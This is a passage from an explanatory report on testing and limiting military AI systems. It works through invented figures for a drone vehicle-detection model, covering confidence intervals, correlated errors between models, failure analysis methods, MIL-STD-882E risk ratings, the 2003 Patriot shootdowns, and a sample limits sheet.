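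### Pictures that repeat one another

A test set of 300 pictures may contain far fewer than 300 independent trials. Suppose the pictures are 30 frames from each of ten drone flights. The light, the terrain and the vehicle hardly change during a flight, so a model that detects the vehicle in the first frame will probably detect it in the other 29.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, sets out a standard correction for a similar problem, in which a model sorts texts and several texts come from the same person. Applied to the drone pictures, it divides the number of pictures by the design effect:

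design effect = 1 + r(B − 1)

Here B is the number of frames per flight, and r is the share of the variation in results that lies between flights rather than within them. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9 and the 300 pictures count as about 77 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 3.8 percent. If every frame in a flight gave the same result, r would be 1, and the team would effectively have ten independent trials and could rule out only rates above 26 percent.

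A test with no failures cannot be used to estimate r, because its results do not vary. The team has to take r from earlier tests or be cautious and count flights.

Scripted exercises have the same problem. If the opposing column takes the same road at the same hour in all 40 runs, the team has mostly repeated one trial. Choosing the road, hour and formation at random for each run would provide much more information.

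Choosing test pictures at random also removes the need to assume that the model is equally likely to fail on every picture. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that learned models fail more often on some inputs than others, so a pass rate can mislead. But if testers draw pictures at random from the conditions of use, hard pictures appear as often in the test as they will in the field, and the pass rate is a fair estimate of the model's average success rate there.

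A representative sample is hard to draw. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) works through an example in which a car's software must recognise stop signs. With 100,000 test images, the software meets the example's safety target if it misses fewer than 149 signs, provided that the images are representative of public streets in Germany. Somebody could collect those images by driving around Germany, but nobody can sample the places, seasons and vehicles of the next war in advance, so a military test usually supports a claim about the conditions that officers listed as likely.

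### Fifty vehicles in snow

In the invented test from the previous section, the model found 24 of 50 vehicles in snow. If its true recall in snow is q, the share it finds in a test of n vehicles will vary around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). In about 95 percent of tests, the result falls within 1.96 standard deviations of q. The Wilson interval contains every value of q for which the observed 48 percent would fall within that range. Its ends are the values of q that satisfy

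(0.48 − q)² = 1.96² × q(1 − q)/50

This is a quadratic equation. With s for the observed share and z for 1.96, its general solution is

q = [s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which gives about 35 percent and 61 percent. The model may therefore find barely a third of the vehicles in snow or well over half. Its expected recall in the invented winter campaign, which came out at 66 percent, could be anywhere from about 60 to 73 percent on account of the snow figure alone. By contrast, the 736 of 800 vehicles that the model found in clear weather give an interval of 90 to 94 percent.

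A simpler formula, common in textbooks, replaces q in the standard deviation with the observed share. For 24 out of 50 it gives nearly the same interval, but for 50 out of 50 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never misses. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 runs from 93 to 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the simpler method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Anglin found much larger shortfalls in simulations with high recall and fewer than 50 cases. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval among other options.

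The team would need about 380 vehicles to estimate recall in snow to within 5 points either way, because halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times the sample. If one snow picture in a hundred shows a vehicle, the team would need about 38,000 randomly chosen pictures to get that many. Most teams would instead park vehicles in the snow and photograph them. This is a reasonable way to measure recall, but vehicles then appear in a much larger share of the test pictures than of the pictures a drone takes on a mission.

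### When targets are rare

Most alerts are false when targets are scarce, as in the earlier example of rare vehicles. If the drone passes over 10,000 vehicles in clear weather, 100 of them military, a model with 92 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate (invented, as before) correctly flags 92 military vehicles and wrongly flags 495 others. Only 16 percent of its 587 alerts are right.

If b is the share of vehicles that are military, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

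bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When b is small, the false alarm rate matters much more than recall. Even a model with perfect recall would be right in only 100 of 595 alerts, or 17 percent. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent for half the alerts to be right, and to about 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be right. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent requires testing the model on 2,995 independent civilian vehicles without a single false alarm, and a team that spends its whole budget on photographing tanks will not have that data.

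Analysts with enough time could check all 587 alerts and discard the wrong ones. Another option is to have a second model check them.

### Two models that agree

Hill and Blair would use such cross-checks much more widely, including for strategies that no commander can understand. They take the idea from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only when independently calculated firing data match within a tolerance. In "calibration by consensus", several separately built AI systems analyse the same problem, and a recommendation is considered trustworthy if they agree on it. In "calibration by disagreement", a person reviews conflicting answers for bias, bad data or unpredictable behaviour. Both checks run at machine speed, and the commander receives only recommendations that have passed them.

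The value of agreement between models depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions (0.1 × 0.1) and both are right on 81 percent. They therefore agree on 82 percent of questions, and about 1.2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong (1/82).

Now suppose that the two models' errors have a correlation of c, where 0 means that the models err independently and 1 means that they always err together. If each model has an error rate of e, the correlation adds c × e(1 − e) to the probability that both are wrong and the same amount to the probability that both are right. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, it adds 4.5 percentage points to each.

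| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes an agreed answer five times as likely to be wrong. It also halves the number of disagreements that prompt human review, so the check would seem to run more smoothly even though it was less useful.

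The effect is even larger when targets are rare. If the second vehicle model has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and their errors are independent, both models flag about 85 military and 25 civilian vehicles, so 77 percent of the vehicles flagged by both are military. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both models flag about 88 military and 260 civilian vehicles, and only 25 percent are military.

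Recent measurements of the correlation between language models' errors are closer to 0.5 than to 0. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models come from different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. These figures imply that when two of the models agreed, they were wrong in nearly 6 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors had been independent.

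When Hossain and colleagues allowed for some questions being hard for every strong model, the correlation among a wider group of six leading models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. This correction makes little difference to a commander, because the models agree on the wrong answer whatever the cause. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so agreement may not become more informative as models improve.

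Forecasts are closer to the strategic judgements Hill and Blair have in mind. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although eight other models averaged 0.90. Two models may therefore be nearly independent on one kind of task and nearly interchangeable on another, so somebody has to measure their correlation on the task in question.

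Adding models helps less than one might expect. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. Correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half that rate. When models all fail on an open-ended problem, they may give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would alert a person. But on the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

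None of these studies tested image models or campaign plans, so their figures may not apply to either. The team can measure the correlation directly for the vehicle model by running both models on the independent test set and counting the vehicles both miss and the false alarms both raise. Nobody can do this for campaign plans, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

The artillery comparison has the same gap. Two crews who calculate firing data separately will catch each other's arithmetic mistakes, but if both start from an observer's wrong grid reference, their figures will match and the shells will land in the wrong place. Hill and Blair also liken disagreement between models to the adjustment of fire, in which gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first rounds land. Gunners can see how far they are from the target, but comparing two models shows only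 how far apart their answers are. Disagreement is still a good reason to call in a person, since one of the models must be wrong on a yes-or-no question. Agreement deserves much less weight until someone has measured how often the models fail together.

### An enemy who adapts

All these calculations assume that the test is a sample of the conditions the model will operate in later. An enemy who studies the model can make that assumption false, and the Department of Defense guidebook lists adversary responses among the causes of declining performance after fielding.

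An enemy can cheaply lower the share of alerts that are right by using decoys. If it adds 300 inflatable tanks to the 10,000 vehicles in the earlier example, and 90 percent of the decoys fool the model, the model produces 270 more false alerts. The share of alerts that are right falls from 16 to 11 percent, even though the model's recall and its false alarm rate on civilian vehicles are still what the testers measured.

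Suppose the camouflage nets discussed earlier cover one military vehicle in 200, and the model misses only those vehicles. A random sample of 299 vehicles has a 22 percent chance of including none with nets, in which case the model passes without a failure. The testers' claim that it misses fewer than 1 percent of vehicles would be correct, but once the enemy puts the nets on every vehicle, the model will miss them all. A sample of 2,995 would almost certainly have included some of the nets, but no sample can include nets that the enemy has not yet designed.

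A second model may not help, because the enemy can look for a disguise that defeats both. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that when commands rely on similar AI systems, they lose the variety of thinking that helps people notice deception and surprise. Their argument comes from military theory, but it fits the evidence that separately built models often make the same mistakes.

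Testers can let a red team play the enemy and adapt freely, but red teaming does not produce a failure rate. The team may spend two weeks looking for a disguise that works, while a real enemy may spend two years.

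## How to analyse a failure

The invented test team now has a folder of pictures that the vehicle model got wrong, some from scheduled tests and some from the red team. A commander can do little with the folder until the team has reproduced the failures, grouped similar ones, found their causes, and rated how severe and how frequent the harm from each could be. The team then chooses a remedy and tests it. The model's failure to detect 26 of 50 vehicles in snow illustrates each step.

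### Reproducing and grouping the misses

The team reruns each image in which the model missed a vehicle, using the same model version, threshold and image processing. It can do this only if somebody saved the raw video, the settings and a record of what the analyst saw and did. If the model misses the vehicle again, the team can repeat the miss as often as it needs to study it. If the model now finds the vehicle, something between the camera and the analyst's screen was different the first time.

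The installed copy of the model is worth checking early. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes a ship's crew that downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor link. The download breaks off several times, but the crew thinks the update is complete because the checksums that would reveal a damaged file are missing. An investigator who started with the training pictures could spend weeks searching them for a fault that arose during the download.

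The vehicle model gives the same score whenever it receives the same picture, so one rerun is enough. Generative models vary their outputs by design. A model that fails on an input one time in ten will pass a single rerun nine times in ten, and the team would need 29 reruns without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence.

Next the team compares the 26 misses with the 24 vehicles that the model found. Suppose one drone had ice on its lens when it photographed 10 of the 50 vehicles, and the model missed 8 of those. It missed 18 of the 40 photographed through clean lenses. (These figures are invented, like all the others for this model.) The misses in snow now look like two failure modes, one with ice on the lens and one without. The team should confirm the pattern on new pictures, because anyone who sorts 26 misses by enough features will find a striking pattern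 by chance.

### Kinds of cause

Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, presents a classification that students at the Naval Postgraduate School drew up for air and missile defence. It has four types of failure, and each could explain a missed vehicle in snow:

- In an operational failure, equipment malfunctions, as when ice covers the lens.
- In an AI programming failure, the model gives the wrong answer to a clear picture.
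- In a human-machine interaction failure, the model marks the vehicle but the analyst misreads or dismisses the mark.
- In an adversarial attack, the enemy causes the mistake, perhaps by draping the vehicle in white sheets.

The label "programming" is misleading for a learned model. All the code that trains and runs the model may be correct while the fault lies in the training examples or in what the developers chose to optimise. Nagy and Miller reproduce a list of 31 root causes, 11 of which concern the training data or the checks on that data. In one of their examples, somebody labels a turning point on a weapon's route as 1,500 feet high instead of 1,500 metres, so the weapon is likely to fly into the ground.

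### Why the mistakes look senseless

An officer might forgive a model for missing a tank behind a snowdrift, but not for missing one parked in the open that any recruit could spot. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that such mistakes follow from how models learn.

Training fits a function to examples. For instance, a curve fitted to 11 points that lie close to a parabola follows the parabola well where the points are dense. In a wide gap between two points, no training data constrains the curve, so it can drift far from the right value, and a neural network is flexible enough to swing wildly there. The function still returns an answer in the gap, with no sign that the answer is poorly supported. The vehicle model's 40,000 training pictures included only 300 with snow, so its answers in snow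 may depend mostly on what worked in summer.

A model can also go wrong where examples are plentiful. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was asked about a surgeon whom the question identified as a boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to a similar riddle that appears widely online, and the model gave the most likely reply to that kind of question. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a military equivalent in which a system ranks a site as hostile because it resembles past hostile sites, although it has since become a civilian supply point.

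This account gives investigators a good starting point, the training examples most like the failed case, but it fits almost any error after the fact. A picture taken through an iced lens is also unlike most training pictures, so the team cannot tell from this account alone whether to collect more snow pictures or fix the camera.

### Telling a data gap from an iced lens

An experiment can separate the two causes. The team photographs 100 vehicles in each of four conditions, including frosty days without snow on the ground, and gets these invented results for recall:

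| | Clean lens | Iced lens |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | 92% | 41% |
| Snow | 55% | 20% |

Neither ice on the lens nor snow on the ground explains all the misses, because snow lowers the detection rate by 37 points when the lens is clean, and ice lowers it by 51 points when the ground is bare.

The team still hasn't shown that a lack of snow pictures in training caused the 37-point drop, because winter also brings low sun and long shadows. So the developers retrain the model twice, once with 3,000 extra snow pictures and once with 3,000 extra summer pictures. If recall in snow rises to 82 percent with the snow pictures but only to 56 percent with the summer pictures, the missing snow pictures are very probably the cause, since extra data of another kind did almost nothing.

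The two causes call for different repairs. More snow pictures will help with the data gap, but retraining can change the model's answers everywhere, so the team has to repeat the clear-weather tests too. For the iced lens, the drone needs a heater and a check before take-off, though a heater would not help with the 18 vehicles that the model missed through clean lenses. Training the model on iced pictures might help a little, but where ice hides the vehicle completely, the picture has no view of the vehicle to learn from. The model might instead learn to raise an alert whenever it detects tracks nearby, which would add false alarms.

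### Three established methods

Engineers had methods for analysing failures long before machine learning. One of them, failure modes and effects analysis, starts from a list of the system's parts or functions. For each one, analysts ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would follow and how anyone would notice. They record the answers in a table, often with ratings that show which failures need attention first.

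The model is much harder to enter in such a table than the camera, because it may fail in snow, under nets, at 1,250 metres and in conditions nobody has thought of. "Misses a vehicle" is a correct entry but adds nothing to the test report, so the analysts depend on stress tests to find the specific failure modes. The number of rows also grows quickly. Nagy and Miller multiply their 31 root causes by at least 15 weapon functions to get at least 465 combinations. Even that table would list each failure separately, so it could miss how badly the model performs when ice and snow occur together.

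Analysts build a fault tree by working backwards from one bad outcome. They join possible causes with AND gates, where every cause has to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the outcome. If the analysts know the probability of each cause, they can also calculate the probability of the outcome.

The outcome "nobody reports the vehicle" requires both the model and the analyst to miss it. In the invented trial with users, the model alone missed 26 of 50 vehicles in snow, or 52 percent, and analysts without the model missed 15, or 30 percent. If these misses are independent, both will miss about 16 percent (0.52 × 0.30), or 8 vehicles. The analysts who used the model missed 19. If they confirmed all 24 vehicles that the model found, they missed 19 of the other 26, or 73 percent. Some vehicles are hard for both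 people and software to find, and the model's boxes may also have distracted the analysts. The tree can include the 73 percent, but measuring it requires a trial with users.

The branches of a conventional fault tree end in events such as a stuck relay, for which maintenance records may give a rate. The event "model misses vehicle" cannot be broken down into smaller events whose rates are on record.

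System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They consider what would happen if a controller failed to give a command, gave it when it was dangerous, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too late or too soon. They then list the unsafe commands, the circumstances that could lead to them, and constraints on the design.

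Suppose a commander sends a convoy down a road because the drone's screen shows no boxes. The screen looks the same whether the road is clear or snow has stopped the model from detecting what is there. Nothing has broken, but the commander has given a dangerous order because they lacked feedback. Analysts might therefore require the display to show when conditions fall outside the operating envelope. This method suits learned models better than the other two because analysts do not have to find a faulty part or line of code. However, it gives no probabilities and can miss any influence that the analysts left off the diagram. It also normally involves identifying what information about the world each controller acts on, which analysts cannot read from a learned model's parameters.

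### Failures between people and machines

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for the points at which a person and a machine exchange information. They want engineers to apply it during design, before there is any accident to explain. It has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the activity, with separate lanes for the person and the machine. Each goes through its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
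2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each point.
4. Rewrite those failure modes for the particular application.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. The first covers whether the user uses the output as the designer intended, and distinguishes use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The second covers the machine's accuracy, any persistent pattern in its errors, whether its output varies when the input stays the same, its sensitivity to small changes, its handling of uncertainty, and its performance near the edge of the operating envelope.

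Larwood and colleagues apply this to an invented system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, a controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. Tracing forward to the consequences, they find that the controller might stop consulting the system, which is disuse, or follow it without understanding it, which is misuse. Tracing back to the causes, they find that the system might have received data from the edge of its envelope, or that its recommendations might change with every small change in input.

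For the vehicle model, the method would focus on the moment when boxes appear on the analyst's screen. If a box flickers on and off between frames, one analyst may ignore it and another may wait for it to settle, but neither reaction would show up in the model's recall. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing, which they consider specific to each system, and they do not test whether the method finds failures that other methods miss. The method offers useful prompts, but it cannot show how likely any of these failures is.

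### Rating severity and likelihood

US programmes rate risks with the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition includes a change from September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the change added civilian harm to the standard and lists no amendments to the risk tables. DeLuca (2024) reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, but an Air Force supplement dated May 2026 still refers to this edition.

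The standard combines the severity of a mishap with its probability over the life of one item, such as a single drone:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
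| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: may be assumed not to occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is negligible if it could cause no more than minimal environmental damage, a loss below $100,000 and an injury that doesn't lead to a missed day of work.

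Severity is usually the easier rating. Suppose gunners use the vehicle model to check that no friendly vehicle is in the area they are about to shell. If the model misses one, the shelling could kill its crew, so the severity is catastrophic.

To rate the probability of an accident, the team has to estimate more than the model's recall. Suppose a drone supports 400 fire missions in its life, a friendly vehicle strays into the area on one mission in 50, and a radio check fails to catch it one time in four. In clear weather the model misses 8 percent of vehicles, so the expected number of such accidents is 400 × 0.02 × 0.08 × 0.25, or 0.16. The chance of at least one is about 15 percent, which the team might call remote, making the risk serious. In snow, the model misses 45 percent of vehicles with a clean lens, so the expected number is 0.9 and the chance is about 59 percent. The accident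 is now likely to occur sometime, and the risk is high.

The model is the same in both cases. Three of the four numbers describe how soldiers and radios behave, and a blizzard that hides vehicles may also disrupt the radio check. Testing the model could not establish those three numbers. An ordinary test could not support the lowest rating either, because the standard generally puts it below one in a million. If that meant one failure in a million trials, the team would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

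An error rate is different from the probability of an accident, though the two are easily confused. Nagy and Miller imagine a model that is 90 percent accurate at telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower, and they treat the other 10 percent as the likelihood that it will identify a hospital or church as the target. But that 10 percent includes launchers that the model missed, and the danger to a hospital also depends on how many hospitals the weapon flies past and whether anyone checks the target it selects.

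The Department of Defense acknowledges a similar problem for all software. Its standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Programmes therefore combine the severity of a potential mishap with the software's degree of control over hardware to decide how thoroughly to examine the software. If a mishap could be catastrophic and the software acts with no possibility of safe intervention, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. This approach is also hard to apply to learned models. Engineers can inspect the code that runs the vehicle model, but the behaviour that matters depends on the model's parameters.

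### Choosing a remedy and testing it

The standard ranks remedies by effectiveness. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed in order by a design change that reduces it, added safety features, and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. For the misses in snow, retraining would be a design change, and a monitor that sends snow pictures to an analyst would be a safety feature. An order not to use the model in snow is a procedure, which puts it in the weakest group, although it may be the only remedy available this winter.

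Nagy and Miller suggest another way to deal with the difficulty with code. If designers give a person a real part in a function, the function counts as less autonomous, and its rating may fall far enough that nobody has to check the code. They would look for places where the person can observe the machine, predict its next move and direct it. In their example of a delivery robot, the user can check the recipient visually, cancel the delivery or take manual control.

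Such a change can reduce the risk, but it may reduce only the paperwork. The standard gives a lower rating to software that needs a person to complete its commands, on the assumption that there are independent safeguards against each hazard. An analyst who sees only the pictures the model selects cannot catch a vehicle the model missed. Before accepting the lower rating, the team should have to show in a trial that the person prevents the accident.

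Other remedies need the same proof. Suppose the old model finds 28 of 50 new vehicles in snow, all photographed through heated lenses, and the retrained one finds 41. By the Wilson formula, the new model's recall in snow is then probably between 69 and 90 percent. But its recall in clear weather is 89 percent, down from the old model's 92. If its recall in haze is still 80 percent, its expected recall in the winter campaign is about 83 percent, compared with 70 percent for the old model with heated lenses. On the original mix of mostly clear weather, it does slightly worse than the old model, so the choice between versions again depends on where the drone will fly.

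Under the standard, the appropriate authority then has to accept the remaining risk before exposing people to a known hazard, and a user representative has to agree if the risk is serious or high. The programme records each hazard, its remedy, the evidence that the remedy works and the acceptance decision.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot was conventional automation that classified aircraft by rules people had written, so investigators could examine those rules.

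In the British Ministry of Defence's account, the crew that shot down the Tornado on 22 March had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, so they fired. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction.

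The official findings emphasised different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the query, and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British inquiry treated the transponder as one contributory factor, along with Patriot's wide criteria for anti-radiation missiles and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight factors from the inquiry, including the Patriot crew's training and the routing of aircraft.

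The choice between these accounts affects the remedy. In a fault tree, the silent transponder, the wide criteria and the permissive rules would sit under an AND gate, because the shootdown required all three. Repairing the transponder would have protected only that aircraft, while narrower criteria or a further check before firing would also have protected the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

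A person launched the missile but was not an effective safeguard, and a rule requiring a person to do so would not have fixed the problems identified afterwards. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". It also called for better means of talking directly to aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, published a summary of its own review in January of that year. According to SpaceNews, the panel found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that identification systems performed poorly, and that the forces could not combine Patriot's data with those from other sensors.

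The panel also found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. Knowing about the failure mode had not been enough to get it repaired.

A learned classifier would have made the inquiry harder, because it would have had no written criteria for investigators to look up, find too wide and correct. They would have had to replay the Tornado's track many times with small changes of speed, height and angle to find where the classification switched from aircraft to missile. Those tests would have covered only flight paths close to the Tornado's, and retraining might have moved the same mistake to another path.

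### Whether failures in trials count against a system

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures by systems from Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. In May, more than a dozen Navy drone boats failed during an exercise off California, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. BlackSea had built the boats, but the reported failures concerned Anduril's Lattice software, which the boats were running. In August a test of Anduril's Anvil drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it tests constantly, fails often and uses the failures to improve its products.

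A trial programme that finds no failures may simply have been too easy. A commander can plan around a model that is known to miss half the vehicles in snow, but may not know about the problem if nobody has tested the model in snow. Punishing companies for every failure would also encourage them to choose easy tests.

That defence is incomplete until the company has explained the failure and shown that a repair works. Until then, the failure counts against the version that failed. It counts more if the trial resembled the mission than if testers were searching for extreme conditions. It counts even more if the same fault returns after a claimed repair. A count of failures is hard to interpret without the number and difficulty of the trials.

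Safety during the trial is a separate matter. The Department of Defense standard requires the appropriate authority to accept the risks of a test or demonstration before anyone is exposed to a known hazard. If the sailors' warnings were justified, the value of finding faults does not excuse putting them in danger.

The Journal also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. The soldiers were using the drones in a war, so these failures cannot be defended on the grounds that trials exist to find faults.

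## How to write limits and make them hold

Some weaknesses remain after testing and repair, so a commander has to decide where soldiers may use the vehicle model. In the invented example, the retrained version still has to pass a full round of tests, so the drones will fly this winter with the original model and unheated lenses. The limits below apply to that setup, and all figures for it are invented.

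### From test results to restrictions

A commander needs a rule for deciding how analysts may use a model, based on its measured performance. Suppose the rule uses the lower end of the Wilson interval for recall. If that value is at least 85 percent, analysts may use the model to guide their search. If it is between 70 and 85 percent, they also need a second source, and if it is below 70 percent, they may not use the model.

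| Weather | Vehicles found | Recall | 95% interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 736 of 800 | 92% | 90–94% | Authorised |
| Haze | 120 of 150 | 80% | 73–86% | Second source required |
| Snow | 24 of 50 | 48% | 35–61% | Not authorised |

Under this rule, a small test sample counts against the model. The retrained version found 41 of 50 vehicles in snow, a recall of 82 percent with an interval of 69 to 90 percent, so the lower end falls just short of the 70 percent bar. If it had found 164 of 200, the recall would be the same, but the interval would be 76 to 87 percent and analysts could use the model with a second source. The bars depend on the consequences of missing a vehicle, so a commander would set them much higher for gunners who use the model to check for friendly vehicles.

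In the user trial, analysts found fewer vehicles with the model than without it, which is a further reason to ban its use in snow rather than advise caution.

Only some of the limits are based on recall. Recall drops between 1,200 and 1,300 metres, so the permitted heights need a gap there. The rule that an alert is a cue and not an identification is based on how rare targets are, since their rarity makes most alerts false. The limits on terrain and video source are based on what the test pictures showed and which camera took them.

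Each limit also has to refer to something that people or instruments can observe. "Clear weather" is too vague if one analyst calls a scene clear and another hazy. The testers should record visibility in kilometres for every test picture, so that the limit and the test results use the same measure. The sheet should list what is permitted and exclude everything else, because a list of prohibitions would allow any condition that nobody had thought to test.

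### A limits sheet for the vehicle model

An invented one-page sheet might read as follows.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| System | Vehicle model 1.0 with camera type A, on live video from the drone that carries it |
| Task | Searching for military vehicles. Not for checking that an area is free of civilians or friendly forces |
| Users | Analysts who have passed the course on this version |
| Place and time | Farmland and open woodland in the northern sector, in daylight, until 31 March |
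| Height | Up to 2,000 metres, except from 1,150 to 1,350 metres |
| Clear weather: visibility of 5 km or more | Authorised |
| Haze: visibility of 2 to 5 km | Second source required |
| Snow, falling or on the ground | Not authorised |
| Ice on the lens, smoke, or any condition not listed | Not authorised |
| Meaning of an alert | An alert is a cue and not an identification. No alert does not mean no vehicle |
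| Changes | Void after any change of model or sensor |
| Exceptions | Brigade commander only, in writing, for one flight |

In haze, the second source has to search the same ground independently, because a source that only checks the model's alerts cannot catch the vehicles the model missed. Suppose the model misses 20 percent of vehicles in haze and a radar misses 30 percent in any conditions. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). A second image model watching the same video would probably help much less, because haze could make both models miss the same vehicles.

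### Limits in memory and limits in software

Some limits on the sheet work only if people remember them. Suppose a crew remembers the snow rule on 95 percent of snowy flights. If flights are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 such flights is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Crews are also most likely to forget when they are tired or under fire, which may be when a mistake would do the most harm.

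Software can enforce limits on things it can measure. It can read the drone's height, position and clock, and hide the model's detection boxes when any of them is out of bounds. It can enforce the limit on changes by computing a short fingerprint of the model file and not running if the fingerprint differs from the one the testers approved. That check would not detect a new video compressor between the camera and the model unless the fingerprint covered the compressor too.

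The line on alerts is harder to enforce. Fire-control software could reject any target whose only source is the vehicle model, but a hurried analyst could enter a made-up second source. The log would show this only afterwards.

A lock that nobody can override may deny soldiers a flawed tool in an emergency when they have no better one. But if anyone can override it, soldiers will soon do so routinely. The invented sheet therefore lets only one named commander make exceptions, and each exception expires at the end of the flight.

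### Bounds, thresholds and detectors

Geographic and time bounds are the simplest mechanism. The system compares its position with a stored boundary and its clock with a deadline, and stops when it reaches either. The boundary has to allow for reaction time, since a weapon flying at 50 metres per second that takes four seconds to abort will travel another 200 metres. Jamming or false navigation signals can cause errors in the system's position estimate, and a person can enter the wrong coordinates. Even a perfect boundary does not keep people from entering the area. A bus at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour, so a road that was empty when the commander approved the area may be in use when the weapon arrives. A short deadline reduces this risk.

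A confidence threshold uses the model's own score. Suppose the vehicle model raises an alert when the score is above 0.7, sends pictures that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to an analyst, and ignores the rest. This works if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which may not be the case in snow. If 4 of the 26 vehicles that the model missed scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other 22 scored below 0.3, the analyst would receive only the 4.

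A model can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data because of how it computes the score. Many models add up evidence for and against a vehicle into a total, z, and convert it with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

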